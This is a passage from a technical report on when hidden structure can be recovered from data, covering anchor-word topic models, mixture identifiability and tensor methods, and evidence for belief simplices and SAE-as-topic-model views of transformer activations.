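The hardness result is consistent with the recovery guarantee because the two concern different data. An algorithm for maximum likelihood has to find the best fit to any collection of documents, including one built to encode a graph, while the anchor method only has to succeed on documents drawn from a separable topic model. Separable topics are identifiable even if a particular algorithm is slow to find them, because they are uniquely determined in the limit of infinite data.

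### Anchor words against Gibbs sampling

Researchers often fit topic models by Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly redraws the topic of each word given the current topics of all the other words. If it runs long enough, it samples from the correct distribution over topics, but nobody has a useful general bound on how long that takes.

Arora and colleagues compared Gibbs sampling with the anchor method on 295,000 *New York Times* articles with a vocabulary of 15,000 words and 1,100 abstracts from the machine-learning conference NIPS with a vocabulary of 2,500. To measure errors against known topics, they fitted a 100-topic model to each collection by Gibbs sampling and generated artificial documents from it. On the artificial abstracts, at every collection size they timed, the anchor method took at most 7 seconds to count the word pairs, less than 6 to find the anchors, and between 33 and 50 for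 the recovery step. The time for Gibbs sampling grew in proportion to the number of documents, and overall the anchor method was at least ten times as fast.

Gibbs sampling was more accurate than the anchor method on small collections. On the artificial abstracts, the anchor method matched or beat Gibbs sampling when there were at least 40,000 documents, with much less variation between topics. On the real documents, Gibbs sampling gave unseen text a slightly higher probability. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.0001) but smaller than the variation between documents. The most probable words in the anchor method's topics occurred together more often, but Gibbs sampling produced topics that shared fewer words.

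The two methods did not always find the same topics in the *New York Times*. In the best-matched pair, both topics were about baseball, but the anchor method's top words included the Anaheim Angels where the other method's had "pitch". In the worst-matched pair, one topic began "file, sport, read, internet, email" and the other "web, site, com, www, mail".

The researchers also used the artificial documents to test what happens when separability fails. *Learning Topic Models*, a later article by Arora, Ge and colleagues about the same work, reports that only about 80% of the topics fitted by Gibbs sampling had anchor words. With the exact matrix Q, equivalent to infinitely many documents, the anchor method still made errors. The researchers then added an artificial anchor word to every topic, as probable as the topic's most common word. The error of the original matrix-inversion method fell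 to zero, and that of the newer method came close to zero. The remaining error came from stopping the numerical optimisation early. So the earlier errors came from the missing anchors, and more text would not have removed them. Correlation between topics made recovery from a finite collection worse, but with the exact Q the error was the same as for uncorrelated topics.

### Recovering topics without anchor words

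Separability is sufficient for recovery but not necessary. Methods based on triples of words can recover topics without anchor words, though the standard ones require uncorrelated topics. *Anchor-Free Correlated Topic Modeling* (Huang, Fu and Sidiropoulos, 2016) gives a method that uses only pairs of words and allows topics to be correlated. Among all valid factorisations Q = ARAᵀ, it chooses the one with the smallest |det R|. If one set of topics can be written as weighted averages of another, the other set gives a value at least as small, so the rule favours topics that are as different from one another as the data allow.

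They prove that this rule finds the true topics, up to order, if the topics are "sufficiently scattered" and Q has rank K. With three topics, the scattering condition can be drawn in a triangle whose corners stand for the topics. Each word's row of A, divided by its sum, gives the word's shares in the three topics, and these shares determine the word's position in the triangle. An anchor word lies at a corner. Separability requires a word at every corner, so that the weighted averages of the points fill the whole triangle. Sufficient scattering only requires these averages to cover the triangle's inscribed circle, with a further condition on where the boundary of the region they fill may touch the circle.

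Suppose there are six words and each occurs in exactly two of the three topics, so there are no anchor words. Each word is three times as common in one of its topics as in the other. Each topic then gives probability 0.375 to two words, 0.125 to two more and zero to the last two. The hexagon formed by the six points leaves out the corners of the triangle, where one topic's share exceeds 3/4. The circle extends only to a share of 2/3, so it fits inside the hexagon and the theorem applies. If each word were only twice as common in its main topic as in its other topic, the hexagon's edges would touch the circle and the condition would fail.

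This relaxation does not help when there are only two topics. The triangle becomes a line segment and the circle becomes the whole segment, so the relaxed condition still requires a word at each end, as separability does. In the example with the impure "judge", the determinant of R is 0.15 for the true topics and 0.113 for the wrong ones, so choosing the smallest determinant also gives the wrong topics.

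Huang and colleagues report that their method compared favourably with earlier methods on the TDT2 and Reuters-21578 news collections, as measured by topic coherence, topic overlap and accuracy in grouping documents. These measures assess usefulness and do not show that the real topics satisfy the condition. Ge and Zou proposed another relaxation, in which an anchor word may belong to a small group of topics instead of one.

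### How many topics are there?

We have to choose K before running the greedy search. If we knew Q exactly, we could get K from its rank, since Q has rank K when A and R both do, but sampling noise usually gives an estimated Q a higher rank. The search returns as many words as we request, so if K is too large, some of the extra "corners" are noisy rows, and if K is too small, the search stops before it has found every topic. Bing and colleagues found the method of Arora and co-authors generally fast and accurate with the right K but very sensitive to a wrong one.

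Their own method finds the anchors first and then counts the topics. It divides each Q_ij by the overall probabilities of both words, which shows how many times more often the pair occurs than it would if the two words were independent. In the original example, with the pure anchors, the rows become:

- goal: 1.6, 1.2, 0.4
- court: 1.2, 1.07, 0.8
- judge: 0.4, 0.8, 1.6

A word is an anchor if the largest entry in its row is also the largest in that entry's column. "Goal" and "judge" are anchors. The largest entry in the row for "court" is 1.2, in the column for "goal", but that column also contains 1.6, so "court" is not an anchor. Anchors of the same topic have their largest entries in one another's columns. The method uses this to group them, and the number of groups is K.

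The method needs one assumption beyond separability and full rank. After adjusting for how common the topics are, each topic must occur together with itself more than with any other topic. Under further conditions, the method estimates the number of topics, K, correctly with high probability and reaches the best possible error rate up to a logarithmic factor. But it can't detect an impure anchor. If sport's word probabilities are (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), "goal" and "judge" still pass the test, and the method counts two topics.

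Choosing K can also involve judgement. Ke and colleagues analysed abstracts from a collection of 83,331 statistics papers, published in 36 journals between 1975 and 2015, and used the estimated anchor words to decide on K = 11 and to name the topics.

### Do real topics have anchor words?

Arora and colleagues said that topics fitted to various kinds of data were separable, but their cited source was a personal communication from David Blei, who co-invented a widely used topic model. The later figure of 80% is more precise and less favourable, because the theorem requires an anchor word for every topic. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions and a Provably Efficient Algorithm* (2015) cites several papers in which fitted topics were approximately separable.

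A more basic problem is that finding anchor words in fitted topics doesn't show that the topics behind the text have them. In the three-word example, a model with anchor words fits the documents exactly as well as a model without them, so a fitting method could return either.

There is also a mathematical argument for expecting separability in large models, which Ding, Ishwar and Saligrama (2015) make in *Most large topic models are approximately separable*. According to *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions and a Provably Efficient Algorithm*, if the topics are independent draws from a Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution over sets of probabilities), the probability that they are approximately separable approaches one as the vocabulary grows sufficiently faster than the number of topics. Ding calls this an "inevitable consequence" of having few topics and many words, and supports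 it with simulations using parameters from standard text collections.

A simplified calculation shows why vocabulary size matters. Suppose there are 100 topics and each word has a 0.95 probability of being negligible in any given topic, independently of the others. The probability that a word is an anchor word for a particular topic, meaning that it is negligible in the other 99 topics but not in that one, is 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹, or about 0.0003. With a vocabulary of 15,000 words, each topic has 4.7 anchor words on average, but with 2,500 words it has only 0.8.

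The calculation depends heavily on independence, which real topics probably lack. Tennis and football share words such as "match" and "score" because the subjects are related, and a larger vocabulary adds more shared words as well as specialised ones. *Learning Topic Models* (2021) similarly objects that topics in practice are commonly correlated and tend to share keywords, so they are not separable. The objection is strongest for closely related topics, while a broad topic in a large vocabulary could still have a few words that almost never occur elsewhere. This approximate separability is enough to recover topics approximately, provided those words are rare enough in other topics.

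## When can the components of a mixture be recovered?

In a mixture model, each observation comes from exactly one hidden component, whereas a topic model blends several topics in each document. For example, if each text is in either the past or the present tense, we can treat the texts' activations as coming from a mixture of two components, one per tense. The difference between the components' means would then be a concept direction, which we could find without labels. Two kinds of assumption can make the components identifiable. Either each observation includes at least three measurements that are independent of one another given its component, or the components have a known shape, such as a Gaussian.

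### Two boxes of coins

Suppose a box holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin, which land heads with probability 0.2 and 0.8. We draw a coin, toss it a few times, record the results and put it back. In a second box, 36% of the coins land heads with probability 0.1 and the other 64% with probability 0.725. The probability of n heads in a row is the average of the nth power of the coins' biases:

| Record | First box | Second box |
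|---|---|---|
| One toss, heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two tosses, both heads | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Three tosses, all heads | 0.26 | 0.244 |

The first two rows determine the probability of every record of one or two tosses, so we can't tell the boxes apart from such records, however many we collect. With three tosses per record, a few hundred records are usually enough, because exactly two heads come up 24% of the time with the first box and 28.7% with the second. Squires and Ravikumar's example with the features u and v is the one-toss version of this problem.

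When there are more kinds of coin, each record must contain more tosses. *Dirichlet Moment Tensors and the Correspondence Between Admixture and Mixture of Product* (Do, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) gives a general bound. If we know there are K different coins, 2K − 1 tosses per record are enough to identify their biases and proportions. Three coins therefore require at most five tosses per record.

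### Why a third view helps

Each toss is a view of the hidden coin, meaning a measurement that depends on it. The views are conditionally independent, because once we know which coin was tossed, the result of one toss doesn't help us predict another.

Let the columns of M be the outcome probabilities of the components, and let w contain the components' weights. The table of probabilities for pairs of outcomes is

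P = M diag(w) Mᵀ.

Many choices of M and w can give the same P, for the same reason that X = AC has many factorisations. Now keep only the records whose third view had a particular outcome x. This multiplies each component's weight by m_x, its probability of producing x, so the new table is T = M diag(w) diag(m_x) Mᵀ. If M is invertible,

TP⁻¹ = M diag(m_x) M⁻¹.

We can compute the left side from the data, and its eigenvectors are the columns of M up to scale. *A Method of Moments for Mixture Models and Hidden Markov Models* (Anandkumar, Hsu and Kakade, 2012) bases an algorithm on this relation. For the first box, P has rows (0.34, 0.16) and (0.16, 0.34). T, which includes only the records whose third toss was heads, has rows (0.26, 0.08) and (0.08, 0.08), so TP⁻¹ has rows (0.84, −0.16) and (0.16, 0.16). Its eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.2, and its eigenvectors are proportional to (0.8, 0.2)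 and (0.2, 0.8), which are the two coins' probabilities of heads and tails.

This calculation requires the components' outcome distributions to be linearly independent. A theorem of Kruskal's needs less, and Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2008), in *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables*, apply it to a wide range of models with hidden classes. For each view, make a matrix with one row per component, containing that component's outcome probabilities. The matrix has Kruskal rank I if every set of I rows is linearly independent and I is the largest number for which this is true. With r components of positive weight and three conditionally independent views, the components and their weights are identifiable up to relabelling if

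I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2.

With two coins, each toss has Kruskal rank 2, so three tosses give a total of 6, which is just enough. With three coins, the total must be at least 8, but each toss still has rank at most 2 because it has only two outcomes. Five tosses are enough if we group them into three views of two, two and one tosses, which have ranks 3, 3 and 2.

Tosses of the same coin are inefficient views because their order carries no information. If we instead record different yes-or-no features of each observation, Allman and colleagues show that 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 features are enough for r components, where ⌈·⌉ means rounding up. For 16 components, that is 9 features, compared with 31 tosses under the earlier rule. The result is generic, meaning that it holds for all parameter values except possibly a set of measure zero. It fails, for example, when two components have identical distributions,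 because the data then determine only their combined weight.

A mixture model can have fewer parameters than the table of outcomes has free probabilities and still not be identifiable. For example, a model with three components and four yes-or-no features has 14 parameters, and its table of outcomes has 15 free probabilities. Goodman showed that the model's distributions fill only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many parameter settings give the same distribution.

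The views can also come from a sequence. In a hidden Markov model, a hidden state changes from step to step and each observation depends only on the present state, so past, present and future observations are conditionally independent given that state. With ten hidden states and four possible symbols, Allman and colleagues' theorem requires only five consecutive observations, while an earlier result required 19. They assume throughout that the number of components is known.

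### The tensor method

Kruskal's theorem gives conditions for a unique answer but no way to compute it. Anandkumar, Ge and colleagues (2012), in *Tensor Decompositions for Learning Latent Variable Models*, describe an algorithm that also works for continuous views, such as vectors, and uses only their averages. Suppose that all three views have the same mean μᵢ under component i. Averaging the products of coordinates from two views, and then from three, gives

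M₂ = Σᵢ wᵢ μᵢ⊗μᵢ and M₃ = Σᵢ wᵢ μᵢ⊗μᵢ⊗μᵢ.

The tensor μ⊗μ⊗μ is the three-way array whose entry (a, b, c) is the product of coordinates a, b and c of μ. If the views have different means, a linear transformation estimated from pairs of views first makes the means match.

The algorithm whitens M₂ with a matrix W, so that WᵀM₂W is the identity. In the new coordinates, the vectors vᵢ = √wᵢ Wᵀμᵢ are orthonormal. Pairs of views cannot determine which orthonormal vectors they are, because rotation leaves the identity matrix unchanged, as it did the round Gaussian cloud. The third-order tensor determines the rotation. In the new coordinates, it equals Σᵢ λᵢ vᵢ⊗vᵢ⊗vᵢ, with λᵢ = 1/√wᵢ.

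To find one of the vᵢ, the algorithm starts with a random unit vector whose coordinates along them are cᵢ. It multiplies the tensor by this vector twice, which replaces each cᵢ with λᵢcᵢ², and rescales the result to length one. For example, if there are two components with equal weights and the vector starts at (0.8, 0.6), the ratio of its coordinates is 0.75. Each step squares this ratio, giving 0.56, 0.32, 0.10, 0.01 and 0.0001, so after five steps the vector is almost exactly v₁. With equal weights, the corresponding method for matrices would multiply both coordinates by the same number, and the rescaled vector would never change. After finding a component, the algorithm subtracts its term from the tensor and repeats the search. Reversing the whitening then gives the means.

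A tensor estimated from finite data contains some error. Anandkumar and colleagues prove that if the size of this error, ε, is below a constant times the smallest λᵢ divided by the number of components, then with high probability every recovered vᵢ is within 8ε/λᵢ of the true one. The errors do not accumulate from one subtraction to the next. But the means must be linearly independent, and if they are close to dependent, whitening magnifies the sampling errors that make up ε.

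### From mixtures to topic models

The same algorithm can recover topics when the topic proportions follow a Dirichlet distribution, whose concentration α₀ controls how much topics mix within each document. When α₀ is near zero, almost every document has a single topic, and when it is large, every document has nearly the same proportions.

Blending adds terms to M₂ and M₃ in which the words come from different topics, but for Dirichlet proportions we can subtract these terms exactly. Suppose there are two topics and the share of the first is uniform between 0 and 1, so α₀ = 2. Two words from the same document come from the first and second topics, in that order, with probability 1/6. For words from unrelated documents, the probability is 1/4. Subtracting α₀/(α₀ + 1), or two thirds, of the unrelated-document table removes the mixed terms, since 1/6 − (2/3)(1/4) = 0. A similar correction works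 for triples. We need to know α₀ to make these corrections, but not each topic's average share.

Do and colleagues extend this correspondence to documents of any length. In their formula for two words, both words come from a single randomly chosen topic with probability 1/(1 + α₀), as in a mixture, and otherwise each word's topic is chosen independently. For longer documents, the formula averages over all the ways to divide the words into groups that share a topic. The formula can be inverted, so if α₀ is known, a set of topics is identifiable from blended documents exactly when it is identifiable from single-topic documents of the same length.

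The following document lengths are enough in both cases, where K is the true number of topics:

| Topics | K known | More than K topics fitted |
|---|---|---|
| All different | 2K − 1 words | 2K words |
| Linearly independent | 3 words | 4 words |
| Each with an anchor word | 2 words | 2 words |

Two equally identifiable models can require different amounts of data. If we turn the two boxes of coins into blends with α₀ = 1, the gap between their probabilities of three heads shrinks from 0.016 to 0.005, and telling them apart takes about ten times as many records.

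### Assuming a Gaussian shape

With a single view of each observation, we can still recover the components if we know enough about their shape. In the 1960s, Teicher proved that finite mixtures of one-dimensional Gaussians are identifiable up to relabelling, and Yakowitz and Spragins proved the same for several dimensions. In one dimension, the component with the largest variance contributes more to the density far enough to the right than all the others combined (if several tie, the one with the largest mean does). The exact tail of the density therefore determines that component's mean, variance and weight. We can then subtract it and repeat the process for the next component.

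The argument relies on the far tail, where real samples contain almost no points, and overlapping components can need very large samples. Take two equally common Gaussians with means at −δ and δ, each with variance 1 − δ². Their mixture has the same mean, variance and skewness as a standard Gaussian, but its excess kurtosis is −2δ⁴ instead of 0. For δ = 0.5, the random error in an estimate of excess kurtosis is as large as the excess kurtosis itself at about 1,500 observations. For δ = 0.25, this happens at about 390,000, because halving the distance between the means multiplies the sample size by 256. Anandkumar, Hsu and Kakade cite a result by Moitra and Valiant that, without further assumptions, the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the number of components.

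Fitting too many components also slows learning. For topic models and mixtures in which each document has a single topic, Do and colleagues prove that the error of a Bayesian estimate falls roughly as m^(−1/2) with m documents if the model has the right number of topics, but they guarantee only about m^(−1/4) if it has too many. Halving this bound then takes 16 times as many documents instead of four. Their proof assumes that every word has positive probability in every topic, which rules out anchor words.

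The coin example explains the slower rate. Replacing a fair coin with an equal mix of coins at 0.5 − δ and 0.5 + δ changes the probability of two heads by only δ². Sampling error is about m^(−1/2), so we cannot rule out a split of about m^(−1/4). For Gaussians whose variances we also have to estimate, the kurtosis calculation gives a change of only δ⁴, so we cannot rule out splits of about m^(−1/8). Two fitted components may therefore be near-copies of one true component. The difference between their means would then be mostly noise, so it would not give a reliable concept direction.

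More data cannot correct a wrong assumption about the shape of a mixture's components. Suppose one concept value produces a single skewed cluster of activations. A Gaussian mixture can fit the skew only by giving its components different means, because a mixture whose components all have the same mean is symmetric about that mean. If those components are interpreted as separate concept values, the fit gives a direction between two values where there is only one, and a larger sample makes the estimate of that direction more precise.

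### Three views of a concept in a transformer

Allman and colleagues show that a mixture is identifiable under a mild condition if each sample has three views that are independent given the component, even when the component distributions are continuous and their shape is unknown. This report uses an argument from the architecture, not an experimental result, to assess whether a transformer provides such views.

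Activations at different layers are poor candidates, because each layer adds its output to the activations from the layer before. Suppose the activations for past-tense texts have variance 1 along some direction, and the next layer adds an independent update with variance 0.25. The activations at the two layers then have a correlation of 0.89 along that direction, even though all the texts are in the past tense.

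Neighbouring tokens look more promising, but they are not independent given a concept such as tense. Anandkumar, Hsu and Kakade mention treating the words of a sentence as separate noisy signals of its meaning, but words in the same text share an author, a subject and a style as well as a tense. Attention adds to the dependence by copying information between positions. Even if the words came from a hidden Markov model, the activation at a later token would still depend directly on earlier words.

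*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu et al., 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the discrete choices behind a written chain of reasoning are identifiable up to relabelling. The theorem is about the distribution of the text, so it does not imply that the activations at different tokens are independent views.

Another option is to divide the coordinates of one activation into three groups. Anandkumar and colleagues show that, after a random rotation, this works for Gaussian components that are equally wide in every direction, if there are at least three times as many dimensions as components. A stream with 4,096 coordinates could then support up to 1,365 components. But activations for past-tense texts also vary with all the texts' other concepts, and there is no reason for this variation to be equally wide in every direction. Whether the assumption holds also depends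 on the model, since an invertible linear map can stretch round components in one model into elongated ones in another with the same outputs.

Separate passages would be better views if the model processes each one alone, so that attention cannot connect them. Three reviews of the same film by different people might be nearly independent given everything about the film that affects them. But the hidden component would then be the combination of all those factors, including the film's genre and quality.

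Such combinations cause another problem if concepts add linearly in the residual stream. With two yes-or-no concepts, the four means are b, b + a₁, b + a₂ and b + a₁ + a₂. The first and last add up to the same vector as the middle two, so the four means are linearly dependent and the tensor method cannot use them directly. Their Kruskal rank is at most 3, so the ranks from three views sum to at most 9, while the theorem requires at least 10. With ten such concepts, the 1,024 means span at most 11 dimensions. Anandkumar and colleagues note that products of several observations can often restore linear independence, but this requires estimating higher moments, which takes more data.

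## Do transformer activations contain the pure examples that anchor methods need?

Anchor methods recover topics from how often pairs of words occur together, provided each topic has a word that no other topic uses. For a transformer, the equivalent of such a word would be a pure text, one that leaves no doubt about a hidden state, such as whether the passage is about sport. If activations were weighted averages of a few corner points, one per hidden state, the pure texts would lie at the corners, and we could search for them there. Researchers have found activations arranged this way in models given sequences from known random processes. But some of those processes never produce a pure text, and the evidence from ordinary text is preliminary.

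### From anchor words to pure texts

In a topic model, each word's row of Q̄ is an average of the anchor rows, weighted by the probability of each topic given that word. A similar equation holds for next-token probabilities. Let x be the text so far and z the hidden state. If the next token y depends on x only through z, then

P(y | x) = Σ_k P(z = k | x) P(y | z = k).

The next-token probabilities after x are therefore a weighted average of K fixed distributions. The weight on the kth distribution is P(z = k | x), the probability of hidden state k given x. A text that makes state k certain gives exactly the kth distribution, so it acts like an anchor word.

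An anchor method applied to activations would need the activations themselves to have this form:

h(x) = Σ_k P(z = k | x) v_k,

where v_k is the corner for state k. The difference v_j − v_k would then be a concept direction, since adding it would replace state k with state j. But the equation for probabilities doesn't imply the equation for activations, and at the last layer the softmax makes a different form more natural.

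### Certainty in probabilities and log-probabilities

The log-ratio of two tokens' probabilities equals f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)), so the final activation is linear in log-probabilities. The comparison that follows is a calculation from this equation, not an experimental result.

Suppose a text's tense determines whether the next word is "was" or "is". The table lists the log-odds for several probabilities of the past tense.

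| Probability of past tense | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 6.9 | infinite |

Texts with probabilities near 1 crowd together on the probability scale but spread out on the log-odds scale, which has no endpoint. A search for corners among the final activations would return the most extreme text in the sample, and a larger sample would usually contain a more extreme one. Averaging probabilities of 0.5 and 0.99 gives 0.745, but averaging their log-odds and converting back to a probability gives 0.91.

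Anchor words cause the same problem. If only the law topic produces "judge", then "judge" has zero probability in a text that is certainly about sport, and its log-probability is minus infinity. Anchor words make topics identifiable from word counts, but they therefore also put the corners of the final layer infinitely far out. In a model that ends in RMSNorm, every final activation has the same length, so the model can only approximate these zero probabilities.

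Corners can lie at a finite distance if the hidden state leaves the next token uncertain. Suppose state A produces the letter F with probability 0.9 and state B produces it with probability 0.1. Certainty about A gives F log-odds of 2.2, and certainty about B gives −2.2. A belief of 0.75 in A gives log-odds of 0.85, whereas a straight line between the two ends would give 1.10. Even so, a straight line fits the log-odds with an R² of 0.99 for beliefs of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A good linear fit between activations and beliefs is therefore weak evidence that a layer stores probabilities instead of their logarithms. If the states instead produce F with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, the log-odds at certainty are ±6.9 and R² drops to 0.91.

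The softmax equation applies only to the final activation, so earlier layers could still store probabilities or proportions.

### What a one-layer transformer learns from topics

Li, Li and Risteski (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure*, studied a case in which each word belongs to exactly one topic, so every word is an anchor word. They trained one-layer transformers to fill in missing words. They note that the best scores under the usual cross-entropy loss are often infinite, and they prove their theorems for squared loss instead.

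Their simplified model shows how an early layer could contain a simplex. If attention weights all positions equally, it averages the vectors of the document's words. Let m_k be the average vector of the words in topic k, and θ_k that topic's share of the document. In a long document, this average is close to Σ_k θ_k m_k, which involves no logarithm and is a point in a simplex whose corners correspond to single-topic documents. But every document in their theory contains several topics in equal shares, so no document is at a corner.

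The theorem about word vectors concerns their average inner products. With ten words per topic and the masking rates from the paper's experiments, this average is about 0.12 higher within a topic than between topics. Rotating all the word vectors together leaves every inner product unchanged, so the theorem shows that the model learns the topics, but it does not identify a direction for any of them.

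Li and colleagues also examined models trained on real text, using topics fitted to Wikipedia and keeping only each topic's most typical words. In BERT, the average cosine between word vectors was 1.1 to 1.2 times as high within topics as between them. In ALBERT, BART, ELECTRA and RoBERTa it was 1.6 to 7.7 times as high, while in a randomly initialised BERT the ratio was 1.00. These comparisons show that words from the same topic have more similar vectors on average, but they don't test whether whole texts form a simplex.

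### Belief simplices in small transformers

The direct evidence for simplices starts with Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained small transformers on tokens from hidden Markov models, for which they could calculate the correct beliefs after every sequence. Let η be the row vector of current beliefs, and let T^(x) contain the probabilities of emitting token x while moving from one hidden state to another. After token x, the new beliefs are

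η′ = ηT^(x) / (ηT^(x)**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones and the division makes the beliefs sum to one. With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty.

One of their processes, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, and the beliefs about its hidden state form a fractal in the triangle. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear regression from the 64-dimensional final activations to the beliefs, and its predictions reproduced the fractal. The result held when they fitted the regression to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the predictions collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

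This is consistent with the logarithms in the softmax equation. Three tokens have only two independent log-ratios, so the outputs determine only two linear functions of the normalised final activation. The other 62 dimensions could store beliefs linearly. The log-ratios themselves may also be close to linear in the beliefs, as in the example with A and B. A language model with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens has much less of this freedom in its last layer.

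Their other main process, RRXOR, has 36 possible beliefs, several of which give the same next-token probabilities. No single layer contained the simplex, so a corner search in any one layer would have failed, but the activations of all layers joined together did contain it. Distances between the true beliefs explained 95% of the variance in distances between the recovered ones, compared with 31% for distances between next-token probabilities. Another researcher hand-built a transformer that solves RRXOR without a linear representation of the beliefs, so training doesn't have to produce one.

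The regressions use the correct beliefs as labels, but an anchor method has to find the corners without labels. To do this, it needs texts whose correct beliefs lie at the corners. Whether such texts exist depends on the process that generates the text. Shai and colleagues illustrate their theory with a process that repeats 0, then 1, then a random bit. After "00", we know that the first 0 was the random bit and the next token must be 1, so "00" is a pure text.

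Now suppose that two hidden states each produce their own letter with probability 0.9 and the other's with probability 0.1, and that the state switches with probability 0.1 after every letter. Even after an endless run of F, the belief in the F state is only 0.89, so no text reaches a corner of the simplex. A corner search would treat 0.89 as 1 and 0.11 as 0, so it would report a belief of 0.7 as 0.76. This is the same error as treating an impure "judge" as an anchor word.

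The process may not determine the hidden states. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences. They expect transformers to learn beliefs over the states of a minimal hidden Markov model. Their experiments used three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For natural language, they expect the simplex to have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a transformer could only store it in compressed form.

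### Beliefs in language models

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested whether ordinary language models form such simplices when they read an unfamiliar process in the prompt. They gave six open models, with up to 9 billion parameters, sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. For every model and process, linear probes at the best layer predicted the beliefs with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. The fit usually became good in the early to middle layers and stayed good. They also changed the part of the activation that the probe used. Setting it to an unrelated point in the simplex made the model's predictions much worse, but patching or steering it with appropriate beliefs left them about as accurate as before.

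An accurate probe does not show that the model uses those particular hidden states. Balcells and colleagues trained probes on activations from one process to predict the beliefs that a related process would assign to the same letters. These probes did notably better than would be possible from the first process's beliefs alone, so the activations also contained more general information about the sequence. For Mess3, beliefs and next-token probabilities are linear functions of each other, so a linear probe cannot show which of them the model stores.

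Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a known hidden variable to generated text that is closer to ordinary prose than letters from a Markov process. A language model wrote documents while a program steered it along one of eight SAE directions arranged in a ring. At each token, the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours. A new transformer with 110 million parameters then learned from these documents alone.

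In the best single layer, a linear probe predicted the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.49. A probe on a second transformer reached 0.41 on the same documents, even though that transformer had no ring to learn because the variable in its training text could jump to any other value. Much of the fit therefore came from recognising the eight kinds of text rather than tracking how the variable moved. Even an ideal observer who knew the steering method exactly identified the active direction only 76% of the time, so many positions were far from pure.

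Jerpelea also separates the geometry of beliefs from that of the average activations for each value. The eight averages lay on a ring in the right order, but activations after a switch might still reflect the previous value, which alone would pull neighbouring averages together. With only text from before the first switch, the ring disappeared from the first two principal components. A search of other planes still found a ring that explained 38% of the variance between averages, and the true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders.

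The same effect matters for directions obtained from a difference of class means. Suppose activations are weighted averages of corners, and let b be the belief in state 1 of two. If other influences on the activations balance out, the difference between the two class means is

(E[b | state 1] − E[b | state 2]) (v₁ − v₂).

With two states, uncertainty shortens the difference between their averages but doesn't change its direction. With three or more, the average for one state may include more of one neighbour than another, which also changes the direction.

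### A search for simplices in Gemma-2-9B

In ordinary text nobody knows the hidden states, so a search has to work without labels. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) ran such a search at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, grouping the 16,384 atoms of a published SAE into clusters whose vectors lay close to a common low-dimensional subspace. For each cluster, Levinson kept only the part of the activation that its atoms contributed and fitted a simplex to it with AANet, a neural network that describes each point as a weighted average of learned corners.

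AANet allows the simplex to be curved in activation space, so a successful fit does not establish that the simplex is flat, as an anchor method needs. Before using AANet on Gemma, Levinson tried it on a small transformer trained on five hidden processes at once. The method recovered all five, with an average R² of 0.61.

The search in Gemma produced 13 candidate clusters of 4 to 26 atoms. Eleven had three corners and two had four. For comparison, Levinson grouped atoms at random and kept the three groups that passed the same geometric screening. These null clusters had 17, 47 and 51 atoms, so two were much larger than any candidate.

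A cluster of atoms can appear to form a simplex because each atom responds to a different kind of text, with no blending between them. The main test therefore measured whether a point's position in the simplex predicted next-token log-probabilities better than the best single atom in the cluster did. It used the 50 tokens whose log-probabilities varied most, and ran separately on texts near the corners and texts in the interior.

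Three candidates passed the test near the corners and four passed the interior test. Two passed both, so five passed at least one. A table caption says that one null cluster also passed the interior test, but this appears to be a mistake. The abstract and main text say that none did, and the table lists interior p-values of 1.00 for all three null clusters.

Three null clusters are too few to show much. If five of the 16 clusters had passed at random, all five would have been candidates 29% of the time. The very small p-values for the successful candidates, below 10⁻¹⁴ in several cases, also overstate the evidence, because their calculation assumes that 50 tokens predicted from the same texts are independent.

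Passing the test does not establish a simplex of beliefs either. A position in a triangle has two free coordinates, while a single atom supplies only one number, so two unrelated features could also outperform the best atom. The test also fits log-probabilities, whereas probabilities themselves should be linear in beliefs, although the difference may be small for tokens that remain uncertain.

Levinson then steered the model towards each corner and had another language model judge whether the continuation matched the corner's description. Only eight candidates had reliable enough descriptions for this test. They scored between 0.12 and 0.42, while the null clusters scored between 0.15 and 0.36. Only one of the five candidates that had passed the prediction test was among these eight, so at most one cluster could pass both tests.

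That cluster had the highest steering score, 0.42. Its six atoms seem to concern grammatical person, with corners for third-person, first-person and second-person text. But the judge could hardly recognise the second-person corner even in unsteered text, and 8,258 of the 10,536 examples near corners were near that one. In the interior of the simplex, where blending should matter most, position had no predictive value (R² = −0.003), while the best single atom had an R² of 0.093. A different cluster, with 26 atoms, had the most consistent predictions, but its corners had no clear interpretation.

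Levinson calls the results preliminary evidence and says that confirming them would require texts with reliable labels for the hidden states.

### Sparse autoencoders as topic models

*Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2026) connects SAEs to topic models through the training objective. It starts from a topic model for embeddings, which are single vectors that represent whole documents or images. To generate an embedding, we draw topic proportions θ, then add up many small contributions and a little noise. Each contribution comes from one topic and has a random strength and a direction close to that topic's average direction.

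The derivation takes three limits or assumptions:

- The number of contributions goes to infinity while each one shrinks, so that their total strength stays finite.
- The directions within a topic stop varying, so that every contribution from topic k points along the same vector.
- Given θ, the total strengths of different topics are independent.

The embedding D is then approximately sWθ plus noise, where the columns of W are the topic directions and s is the total strength. Write a = sθ for the strengths of the individual topics. With a uniform prior on θ and an exponential prior on s, the most probable a minimises

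‖D − Wa‖² / (2σ²) + β Σ_k a_k, with every a_k ≥ 0,

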